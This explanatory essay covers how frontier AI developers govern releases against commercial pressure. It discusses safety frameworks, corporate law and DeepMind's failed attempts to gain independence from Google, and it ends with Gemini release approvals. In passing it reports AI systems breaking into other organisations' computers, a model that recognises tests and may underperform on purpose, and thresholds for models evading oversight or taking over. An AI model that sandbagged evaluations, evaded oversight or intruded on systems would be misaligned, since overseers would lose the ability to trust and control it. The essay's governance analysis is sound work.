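# How frontier AI developers govern themselves against commercial pressure, and DeepMind's position within Google

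## Why would an AI developer need a review that can overrule its product plans?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. They earn money by selling access to their models or building them into other products, so each has a reason to release a new model as soon as it works. These models also pose risks to people who never bought them. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that one of its systems had broken into other organisations' computers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

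Developers say they will hold back a model that fails a safety check, even when the business wants to sell it. They would do so at the release review, where a named person or body approves or refuses the model's release. An override is a decision, made on safety grounds, to delay, restrict or cancel something the business wants.

Whether a company abides by an override depends on who holds power in it. Overrides are hardest to enforce at an embedded developer, meaning a frontier developer that is a division or subsidiary of a larger company with other businesses. Google DeepMind is the best-known example. Its leaders sought independent oversight for years while it was part of Google, and Google now runs the laboratory as a division.

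### What the review decides

Most developers tie the release review to a safety framework, the published rules on which capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development.

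A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires extra protection. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the level for cyber attacks, for example, when it helps attackers enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Google's staff first test how close a model is to each threshold, with an alert set somewhat below it to give early warning. If a model reaches a threshold, they add safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and identity checks on users, attack those safeguards to see whether they hold, and estimate the remaining risk. They also write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The release can go ahead only after what Google calls "the appropriate governance function" accepts the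 remaining risk.

That last step takes judgment. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Reviewers may consider how many people will get the model, how often people have attempted that kind of misuse, and whether a rival's public model already offers the same ability with weaker safeguards. Two honest reviewers could disagree about the same safety case, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on the launch could approve it without falsifying anything.

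A developer can also decide to delay a release. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is a selling point, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

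### Who normally decides in a company

Most companies treat a launch as an ordinary business decision. Product managers propose a date, executives approve it, and the chief executive settles disputes. The chief executive answers to the board of directors, whom the shareholders elect. Many large American companies register in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies most of the rules. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, explains that the board's powers include setting long-term strategy and hiring and firing executives. Shareholders vote on some major transactions, but they cannot order the company to release a model or hold one back. However, Delaware Code's *Board of directors* allows a company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, to give the board's powers to someone else.

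In such a company, the chief executive or the board usually creates the release review and gives it its authority. Either can overrule or abolish it unless the charter or the law prevents this.

Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts generally step in only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own and forbids them to break the law for profit. Within those limits, the business judgment rule keeps courts from second-guessing a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly.

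These duties mostly leave out harm to everyone else. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that directors also had a duty to avoid damaging the wider economy. Most investors own shares in many companies, he said, so directors serve them badly when they raise one company's profit through such damage. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected this theory in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in April 2024. *Delaware Court Affirms Foundational Principle of Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2024), published by Orrick, the law firm defending Meta, highlights the court's description of directors' duties as "firm-specific". They concern the long-term value of the one company, not the economy as a whole.

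The ruling allows caution. Long-term value can involve "a broad spectrum of issues", according to the opinion as quoted in Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta*, and the business judgment rule would protect a board that delayed a model to preserve the company's reputation. But directors of a conventional corporation may weigh other people's interests only so far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Company law therefore gives an ordinary board wide freedom to override a launch on safety grounds but very little obligation to do so. Regulation can add an obligation. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so a board that let managers ignore the company's own framework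 would have a legal problem as well as a safety problem.

### Divisions, subsidiaries and companies with a purpose

A division is legally part of its company. It has no directors of its own, and the parent's executives can replace its head. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own board, but that board has limited independence. Delaware's Supreme Court held in 1988 that the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary must manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders. A federal court concluded ten years later that such directors owe duties to the subsidiary itself, so the law is not entirely settled. The parent still chooses the directors and can remove them, which a subsidiary's board would have to consider if it wanted to refuse a launch.

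Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests alongside a stated public purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. This duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a director satisfies it by making an informed, disinterested decision, unless it is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The people the company is supposed to benefit cannot sue over it. Only shareholders can, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

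A case from July 2026 shows how much discretion the directors have. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that helps international students pay for their studies, was running short of cash. Its board accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their stake from about 25% to about 85% at $2.25 a share, down from $15.50 in the previous funding round in 2021. Other shareholders sued, mainly arguing that the directors had not searched hard enough for a better offer. An ordinary board that sells control of a company must run a process designed to get the best price reasonably available. Cooley reports that the court dismissed the suit, holding that this rule does not bind a public benefit corporation because its directors have three interests to balance. The ruling gives an AI developer's directors a good defence if they accept less money for the sake of the stated purpose, but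 the same deference covers directors who give more weight to money and release a product.

In a nonprofit-controlled company, a nonprofit holds enough votes or appointment rights to choose the company's board. The nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors serve its mission, so in principle they can refuse a launch on grounds that investors would reject. This was the idea behind OpenAI's nonprofit parent. How well this works depends largely on whether the nonprofit can use its votes without wrecking the business that funds it.

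### The incentive to release: an illustration

A well-run company with decent directors can still release a model it should hold back. The simple calculation below uses invented figures to show why.

Suppose a delay would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing society $100 billion. People in the industry discuss accidents on that scale. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet and causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The delay would avoid an expected $1 billion in harm (1% of $100 billion).

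The developer would bear only part of that harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs. Suppose it bears a tenth, or $100 million in expectation. If the delay would cost it $300 million in sales, it loses less by releasing, even though the total expected harm is $1 billion and society would be better off if it waited.

Write *p* for the probability that the delay removes, *H* for the harm, *s* for the share of the harm that falls on the developer, and *C* for what the delay costs it. The developer waits only if

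*s* × *p* × *H* ≥ *C*, which means *s* ≥ *C* / (*p* × *H*).

With these numbers *s* has to be at least 30%. Now put the same model inside a larger company, where it also feeds the parent's search and cloud businesses, and let the cost of delay rise to $800 million. The required share rises to 80%. Society would still come out $200 million ahead by waiting. (The sum counts the developer's lost sales as the whole social cost of delay. Really, customers also lose when a useful model comes late, while rivals pick up some of the sales.)

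Competition weakens the case for delay in two ways. It raises *C*, since a company that releases a model late loses customers to its rivals; *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists faster deployment and lower investment in safety among the effects of a race. It also lowers *p*. If a rival already sells a model with the same dangerous ability, one company's delay prevents much less harm, and Google allows its reviewers to take this into account. If *p* falls from 1% to 0.2%, the delay avoids only $200 million of expected harm, and a developer acting alone has no case for waiting, even for society's sake. A delay might still be well worth it if all the developers waited together.

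Courts and legislatures could close the gap by making developers pay for more of the harm. Until they do, a review that can overrule the product plan is a way to make the company weigh the full $1 billion of harm rather than only the $100 million it would bear itself.

### The case for trusting a rich parent

In the illustration, a large parent only adds to the cost of delay, but it can also make caution easier. A company with profitable advertising and cloud businesses does not need any single launch to pay its staff, whereas a start-up living on investors' money might. The parent also has more reputation to lose, so *s* may rise along with *C*. To bear 80% of a $100 billion accident, it would have to lose $80 billion. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is a 4% fall in the share price, and it is easy to imagine a serious accident causing a fall of that size.

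Investors may even reward restraint. On November 30, 2026, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (how well a model follows its users' intentions and human values). Its shares rose roughly 7% at the opening (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion, so the rise added about $90 billion on paper, far more than any plausible estimate of six weeks' lost sales.

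One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend, and some buyers may have been reacting to them. Anthropic also markets itself on safety and, unlike Google, has no search engine to put the model into. Investors can also reward only the caution they know about. They knew about this delay because the chief executive published an essay about it, but they would not normally learn that a review had approved a doubtful model until something went wrong.

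In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has many times "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That may well be true, but it is a chief executive's account of his own company's restraint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubted that the industry should police itself at all. Even if it should, a delay that the chief executive wants is weak evidence of how the company would treat one he opposes.

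### Five tests

Five questions help to predict what would happen then. They concern a review's authority, information, independence, resources and durability.

A review body has authority if it can block a decision. A committee that advises the chief executive, who then decides, has influence but no authority. It also matters which decisions the body can block. Google requires approval of the remaining risk before a public release and, for models that can speed up AI research, before certain high-risk uses inside the company. It does not require the same approval for further development.

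A body with a veto also needs to see the evidence itself, rather than a summary from the team that wants to launch. One established way to get evidence past management is internal audit, in which staff check whether the company follows its own rules and report to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that such staff could give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and give whistleblowers somewhere to report concerns.

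A review body's independence depends on who appoints, pays and dismisses its members. A safety chief whom the head of product can fire will be selective about which decisions to challenge. An independent director, a board member with no job in the company and no material business ties to it, is safer from that pressure. But shareholders elect directors, and founders with super-voting shares, which carry extra votes, can control the company with a minority of its stock.

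Testing a model properly takes resources, meaning experienced engineers and the same chips that product teams want. Nolan reported that, at the time of Amodei's November plan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

The last test is durability, which depends on who can change the rules. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates, as they should while the science is young. But a company that can raise a threshold the week before its model reaches it is only weakly constrained. Legal form can be fragile too. In 2020 Delaware dropped the supermajority vote that shareholders once needed to turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary one. A charter clause is more durable. In *McRitchie* the Delaware Court of Chancery discussed charters that limit a company's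 purpose, restrict its directors' powers or tailor their duties. Amending a charter generally requires votes by both the board and the shareholders, while amending a safety framework may require only that management approve and publish a new version.

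## How did DeepMind seek independence from Google, and why did it fail?

DeepMind's founders wanted protection that Google could not later remove by itself. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started the company in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They sold it to Google in January 2014. For the next seven years they tried, through several legal structures, to put DeepMind's most powerful technology under people Google did not control, but Google called off the talks in April 2021. Google merged DeepMind with its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

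The fullest account of the talks is in *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) history of DeepMind. Hassabis "cooperated at length" with the book, according to The Critic's *DeepMind delusion* (2026). Mallaby also spoke to Hassabis's collaborators, critics and rivals. He is therefore well informed, particularly about DeepMind's side, but much of his account of private meetings relies on what participants remembered years later, when some of them had fallen out. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the sale agreement or the later term sheets (outlines of a deal written before a full contract).

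### What the founders obtained at the sale

DeepMind sold itself because it needed money. Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who had put in about $2 million in 2010, had stopped investing by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked fundraising, according to a *Book review* of Mallaby's history posted on the forum LessWrong.

Google, Facebook and Elon Musk all wanted to buy DeepMind. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis came away from a dinner with Mark Zuckerberg thinking that Zuckerberg was just as excited about 3D printing as about AI. Musk had no serious computing power, as Hassabis pointed out to him, but Google had plenty. It paid £400 million ($658 million), according to Mallaby at his book launch, recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*.

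With rivals bidding, the founders could ask for more than money. On the day news of the sale broke, Efrati (2014) reported in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to ensure that nobody abused the technology. He cited two people familiar with the deal.

Five years later, Hal Hodson reported a much stronger version of the promise in The Economist's magazine *1843*. He wrote that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary of his article, the contract would stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". Hodson's source was a person familiar with the transaction.

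If that person described the contract correctly, it gave the board control of the technology, not just an advisory role, but only once AGI existed. Google could use everything DeepMind made before then. People still disagree about what would count as AGI, so unless the contract named someone to decide, Google could have avoided the clause by declining to call a system AGI. Futurism reported that some of Hodson's sources doubted DeepMind would ever build AGI.

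The agreement would also have been awkward to enforce. If Google and DeepMind were the only signatories, Google would have controlled both parties once the sale closed. As sole shareholder, it could also have dismissed any DeepMind directors who sued to enforce the agreement before their case was heard. The founders would have been safer if they had signed as individuals, or if an outside trustee had held the right to sue.

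It is also unclear whether the founders were asking for independence from Google, independent oversight of DeepMind, or both. Futurism understood the safeguards to mean that AGI might stay in the hands of Hassabis "and his team". That would have made DeepMind independent of Google without subjecting it to independent oversight. The founders' later proposals also mixed the two aims.

### One meeting at SpaceX

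DeepMind's safety board met once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. DeepMind's leaders explained their plans to attendees including Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. That December, Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, a rival laboratory that began as a nonprofit and counted Hoffman among its backers.

Hassabis was angry. He had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and the *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that they "used what they had heard to double-cross him". But Musk had other reasons to start a rival. He had failed to buy DeepMind the year before, and he distrusted Google, especially after its co-founder Larry Page told him that it was speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. Outsiders cannot tell how much Musk and Hoffman learned at SpaceX that they did not already know.

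The meeting left the founders with the problem of finding suitable outsiders for a safety board. Such people needed to understand AI and have enough standing to resist a company of Google's size. In 2015 few people met both requirements, and those who did were likely to have investments or ambitions in AI. DeepMind could have asked its outside members to sign non-compete agreements and to stay out of discussions that affected their own businesses. Musk would probably have refused, but it would have helped DeepMind to know that before the meeting.

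It also gave Google a reason to be wary of sharing a laboratory's plans with independent board members, because the plans might reach a competitor.

### Project Mario

In 2015, Google reorganized under a new holding company, Alphabet, so that businesses unrelated to search and advertising could run more independently. This made it easier to imagine a more independent DeepMind. The DeepMind founders' attempt to achieve this was called Project Mario, and Mallaby recounts its history.

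The founders wanted a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. By 2016 the negotiations had reached the term sheet stage. According to the *Book review*, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for a body to oversee ethics and safety, but the reviewer thought he lacked the political skill to secure one.

An equal split looks fair, but how it would have worked depends on the independents. Assume that the board decided by simple majority and that each company's three members always voted together. In a dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet, DeepMind would then have needed at least two of the three independents. If each of them sided with DeepMind with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of winning was

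3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

If each of the three independents has an even chance of siding with DeepMind (*q* = ½), DeepMind wins half the time. If one of them is a reliable ally of Alphabet, DeepMind needs the votes of both others, and its chance of winning falls to *q*², or 25%. If that one is instead a reliable ally of DeepMind, DeepMind's chance rises to 75%. One appointment could therefore triple DeepMind's chance of winning, so the power to appoint and replace the independents is at least as important as the number of seats.

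The same split of votes limited the plan as a safety measure. If DeepMind and Alphabet both wanted to release a model, they would have outvoted the independents six to three, so the board could protect DeepMind from Google without protecting the public from a release they both supported. Requiring at least two independents to consent to any release would have provided that protection without requiring a separate company.

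Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products. He had a point, since Google was already using machine learning to rank search results, and in July 2016 DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by up to 40%. Under the proposed board, Alphabet would have held a third of the votes over technology its main business increasingly relied on. Pichai was therefore objecting to the board's power to refuse Google, which was what made the board worth having.

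The *Book review* describes significant tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017 and calls Pichai, as Mallaby portrays him, "a bit myopic about the potential of AI". That seems inconsistent with an objection based on AI's importance. Pichai may have clearly seen AI's value for the next few years of products but given less thought to AGI. The story might also read differently if it had drawn on Pichai's recollections as much as on Hassabis's.

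#### A plan to leave

The founders also looked for a way to do without Google's money. They planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it.

The sum was large for the time but would not have funded DeepMind's research for long. Mallaby, at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that Google was putting nearly $1 billion a year into that research. At that rate, the full $5 billion would have lasted a little over five years, and Hoffman's $1 billion pledge about one year. The founders still had to raise the other $4 billion, and the laboratory's costs were likely to grow.

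Hoffman was also an odd choice to guarantee DeepMind's independence. He had been one of the guests at SpaceX, then backed OpenAI, and in March 2017 joined the board of Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors. He may well have been sincere about safety, but Google could reasonably wonder whose interests DeepMind would serve if it depended on his money.

#### The global interest company

Another version of the plan would have turned DeepMind into a "global interest company", as the founders called it. The name suggests a duty to the world ahead of any one owner. English law has no such form, so the founders would have had to build it from contracts and a custom constitution. The existing form with the closest name is the community interest company, which Parliament created for social enterprises. An asset lock requires such a company to keep its assets for its stated purpose and bars it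 from transferring them to its owners for less than their full value. It can pay dividends only up to a cap.

An asset lock on DeepMind's research would have seriously constrained Google, because a later chief executive could not simply have moved the technology back into the parent company. It would have bound Google more tightly than the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors. This also gave Google, which had paid for the research, more reason to refuse it.

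Under new terms drawn up by 2018, DeepMind would have received $15 billion over ten years, three times what its founders had hoped to raise outside Google. The annual $1.5 billion was about 50% more than Google was then spending on DeepMind. The deal would have given DeepMind both separation and funding, but it collapsed, and the global interest company was never created.

### Two outside panels

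During these talks, DeepMind and Google each tried a more modest kind of oversight by appointing outsiders who could review and comment but not block a decision.

In 2016 DeepMind's health division was building an app to warn doctors of acute kidney injury, using records from the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. DeepMind appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers to scrutinise the division. One of the people involved recalled in the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that DeepMind knew its move into health would attract criticism. He wrote that the prospect of Google getting still more data "quite rightly concerned many people".

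The reviewers published annual reports in 2017 and 2018, which let them embarrass the company if it ignored them. They were under pressure because Britain's data protection regulator found in July 2017 that the Royal Free had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In November 2018 Google announced that it would move the team behind the app into a new division, Google Health. This reorganisation ended the panel, because the work it oversaw was leaving DeepMind.

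Google made its own attempt on March 26, 2019, when it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. The council was to meet four times that year to advise on difficult questions about AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

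The health panel produced some public information, while the council produced nothing. Google also found it hard to choose outsiders whom everyone regarded as legitimate. If the council had held real power, the dispute over its members would have been fiercer, because it would have been about who could block Google's products. A nine-member board for DeepMind would have faced the same dispute over each of its three independent seats.

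### The talks end

In May 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had called off the negotiations late the previous month. According to Singh's (2021) summary of the story, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, DeepMind's leaders had proposed options including a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. The founders believed that no single company should control technology this powerful. Google thought such structures made no financial sense because it had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still funding the loss-making business.

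Hassabis gave his staff the news on a video call. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Google also planned to enlarge its team studying the ethics of AI. DeepMind had drafted rules to keep its technology out of autonomous weapons and surveillance, but Google, as its owner, could change or remove them.

The founders had started with a board that would reportedly take sole control of AGI and ended with one on which Google's executives had the majority. That board may have done careful work, since senior executives can see confidential plans and get answers from engineers, which outsiders often struggle to do. But its members owed their jobs to the company whose projects they reviewed, so it offered little protection if the founders disagreed with Google's leadership, which was the one case they had worried about.

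### Why the founders could not make Google agree

In every negotiation after 2014, Google had the advantage of owning DeepMind, including its intellectual property and its staff's contracts. The founders could resign, but they could not take the code or the patents. Each researcher would have had to decide separately whether to follow them, give up a Google salary and wait out any notice period or non-compete clause. Hodson's account of the sale suggests that Google's control had one exception, for AGI, but even if it did, the exception gave the founders no claim to the work that a new laboratory would have needed to start.

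Google could refuse because it owned DeepMind, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to. Its parent company, Alphabet, let outsiders invest in some of its other businesses. Verily, its life sciences company, took $800 million from the Singaporean state investor Temasek in 2017, and Waymo, its self-driving car company, raised $2.25 billion in March 2020 in a round that included outside investors. Alphabet kept control of both companies, so it conceded far less than DeepMind wanted, but the deals show that it had no general objection to separate structures or outside investment.

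Google needed DeepMind's technology in a way it did not need self-driving cars, because Search could not stay competitive for long without good AI, as Pichai had argued during Project Mario. This was probably the most important reason DeepMind failed to win independence. As the technology improved, the founders had more reason to want an independent board and Google had more to lose by granting one, so waiting hurt the founders' chances.

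The founders also lacked a convincing alternative to staying, so Google had good reason to doubt their threat to leave. Hassabis had sold the company partly to escape fund-raising. To leave, he would have had to raise billions of dollars, buy or rent enormous numbers of chips, and rebuild work that Google owned. The *Book review* argues that an independent DeepMind might have been possible, since OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough money on their own, though with difficulty. But investors funded those companies after language models had begun to look profitable, whereas in 2016 or 2017 DeepMind's founders were asking for money on the strength of research that lost hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

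DeepMind's founders were in their strongest negotiating position in the winter of 2013–14, when they still owned the company and had other bidders. They could have made the sale conditional on a completed governance structure, with named board members, a rule for replacing them, a definition of the technology the board controlled and someone outside Google entitled to enforce the arrangement. They may have asked for some of this and failed to get it. Public information suggests that they got Google to agree in principle to a board and left much of the detail for later, when they had less bargaining power.

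The outside members' own interests hurt DeepMind's bid for independence. After the SpaceX meeting, Google could point to two board guests who had gone on to back a competitor. But they were probably not decisive, because Google would have had the same commercial reasons to refuse a board whose members had no competing interests.

### Google's case

Google had respectable reasons for its decision. The founders had sold the company willingly and wanted Google's computers, and Google then paid for years of research with no certain return. Mallaby rejects the common complaint in London that DeepMind sold too early. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he called the sale a "victory" because the founders had persuaded Californians to pay for a great research laboratory in Britain.

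The business judgment rule would probably have protected Alphabet's directors if they had approved the separation, but they would still have needed to explain to shareholders how giving up control of a technology that Alphabet's main products required served the company's long-term value. Alphabet also risked being held responsible for an independent DeepMind's mistakes. If DeepMind had caused a serious accident using Google's money, chips and name, the public would have blamed Google for decisions it could no longer control, and courts might have been asked to make it pay damages.

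The proposed board may not have deserved more trust than Google's. Nobody would have elected its members. The outside members might have been wealthy technologists with their own interests, and its three members from DeepMind would have been judging their own laboratory's work.

These are good arguments against handing over the company, but they do not address the founders' worry about a single corporation controlling AGI. Google could have met part of that worry without giving up its shares or the intellectual property, by letting an independent body veto a short list of dangerous releases. It is not publicly known whether anyone proposed this. Because the founders tied safety oversight to ownership, funding and corporate form, Google could easily reject the whole package on financial grounds.

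### Would an independent DeepMind have been more cautious?

The 2018 terms would have left DeepMind financially dependent on Google. An income of $1.5 billion a year was generous at the time, but a fixed sum would have covered less frontier research as training costs rose. DeepMind would eventually have had to ask Google for more money, find other investors or fall behind. If it had sought more money, Google or the new investors would have had a chance to renegotiate the board's powers.

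An independent DeepMind would have faced competition too. Hassabis had hoped that the best AI developers would work in a single team, like the Manhattan Project, but OpenAI's founding had already made that unlikely. Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The *Book review* disputes this, arguing that personal rivalries did much to start the race. A different board in London would have changed little if Mallaby is right, but if the review is right, a trusted independent body in 2015 might have kept some of the rivals talking to each other.

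The founders' caution might not have lasted either. When OpenAI's ChatGPT became a huge success in the winter of 2022–23, Hassabis told Mallaby that "this is wartime", and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. By then, DeepMind's three members on the nine-person board he had once proposed might have been voting with Alphabet's.

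## Who can stop a Gemini release today?

Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a new Gemini model needs approval from the laboratory's Launch Review forum, so the forum can formally stop a release. In the report, Google does not name the forum's members or chair, or explain whether an executive can overrule them. How much a refusal would matter depends on the rules the forum applies and who its members work for.

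### Gemini 4 Argon, from testing to release

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over DeepMind in August, announced Google's most powerful model on September 30, 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. Before release, the model had to go through the steps of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, whose version 3.1 dates from April 2026.

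Google's staff first decide whether a model needs the full set of tests. A new frontier model needs them before its first release outside the company. A later version of the same model needs them again only if it has meaningful new abilities that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Google counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from one training run. It released three other Gemini models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in the same few months as Argon. If they share a training run, somebody had to decide whether each needed a new assessment, but the framework identifies the decision-maker only as "we".

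Argon was new, so it needed the full assessment. Google's staff measured how close it came to each threshold, and outside organisations ran their own tests. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers whether the model could recognise a test and underperform on purpose. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that the report was 217 pages long and that Argon's awareness of being tested was much higher than before. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers, so reviewers have to discount good results by an unknown amount. Thezvi also complained that he often could not tell what a score meant, though reviewers inside Google can ask the engineers.

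Staff then add safeguards and estimate the risk that remains. According to thezvi, Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several thresholds. If Google treated any of them as reached, "the appropriate governance function" had to accept the remaining risk before an ordinary release. Under the process described in February, the Launch Review forum also had to approve the launch. Google does not say in either document whether the forum and the governance function are the same body. If they are separate, a model needs two approvals, and Google needs a rule for cases where only one body approves.

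Google gave Argon first to vetted cybersecurity experts through the Fairwind Program. It also took part in a voluntary US government process for early access to powerful models, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the public had to wait while Google used the testers' feedback to improve the safeguards. On October 13, Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. By November 30, Argon was among the models Google had released, according to Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

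Google can also skip the full assessment for a small release. The framework allows this for "low-risk" deployments, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the risk, even when the model has reached a threshold. Access for trusted biosecurity researchers and governments falls into this class, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), and Argon's release to cyber defenders looks similar. The exemption is sensible because outside experts can find problems before the public gets the model. But reviewers who use it may be accepting a risk without the test results they need to judge its size.

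Argon's staged release shows that Google will restrict a model it wants to sell. But Kavukcuoglu announced the restriction himself, so it is hard to know whether a reviewer could have imposed it on him.

### Critical and tracked thresholds

Three of the framework's five Critical Capability Levels concern misuse. A model reaches the first if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to add expected harm on a severe scale. The second is the cyber threshold. The third, which Google calls exploratory, covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The other two levels concern AI research. One applies when models have substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

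In version 3.1, Google added two Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is "significant but not severe". One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers stealth. A model reaches that level if its situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

Reviewers must have an assessment of the remaining risk when a model reaches a tracked level, and a safety case as well when it reaches a critical level. For weapons such as nerve agents, the two levels differ mainly in the words "significant" and "severe", and a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, complained in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not explain the difference. A manager who wanted to avoid a safety case could argue that the likely harm was only significant,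 and a reviewer who disagreed would have no definition to cite. The researcher still welcomed the tracked levels because they make Google start managing a risk earlier.

The rules for accepting risk also vary with the threshold. Google lists rivals' models as a consideration for misuse but not for the AI research thresholds, where the main considerations are how well the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that Google extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach these thresholds because such deployments can be dangerous too.

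The threshold for accelerating AI research may be the next serious test of this system. A model reaches it when its use makes AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Mathur, relaying an interview in the *Financial Times*, reported Kavukcuoglu's view that AI models increasingly help to build their successors and that this had driven the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. Kavukcuoglu's remarks don't prove that Gemini has reached the threshold, but a reviewer who read them would have to ask whether it has. Google says it may judge this partly from information about its own research progress, and the teams Kavukcuoglu runs hold much of that information. If Gemini had reached the threshold, those teams would need a safety case and approval for high-risk internal uses, and Google recommends stronger security for such a model.

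Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, described the policy to Axios in July 2026. If a model were reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, she said, "then we would not be launching". She added that no model had yet reached the biological threshold. Applying the policy still requires someone to decide which safeguards are appropriate.

### What the governance section binds Google to

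Version 3.1 devotes three sentences to governance. Google claims a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure", with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". It says this structure includes "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight".

These sentences commit Google to having reviews and some way to escalate disputes to more senior people. They don't specify who conducts the reviews, which disputes must be escalated, or who settles them. The GovAI researcher called the section thin and asked who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

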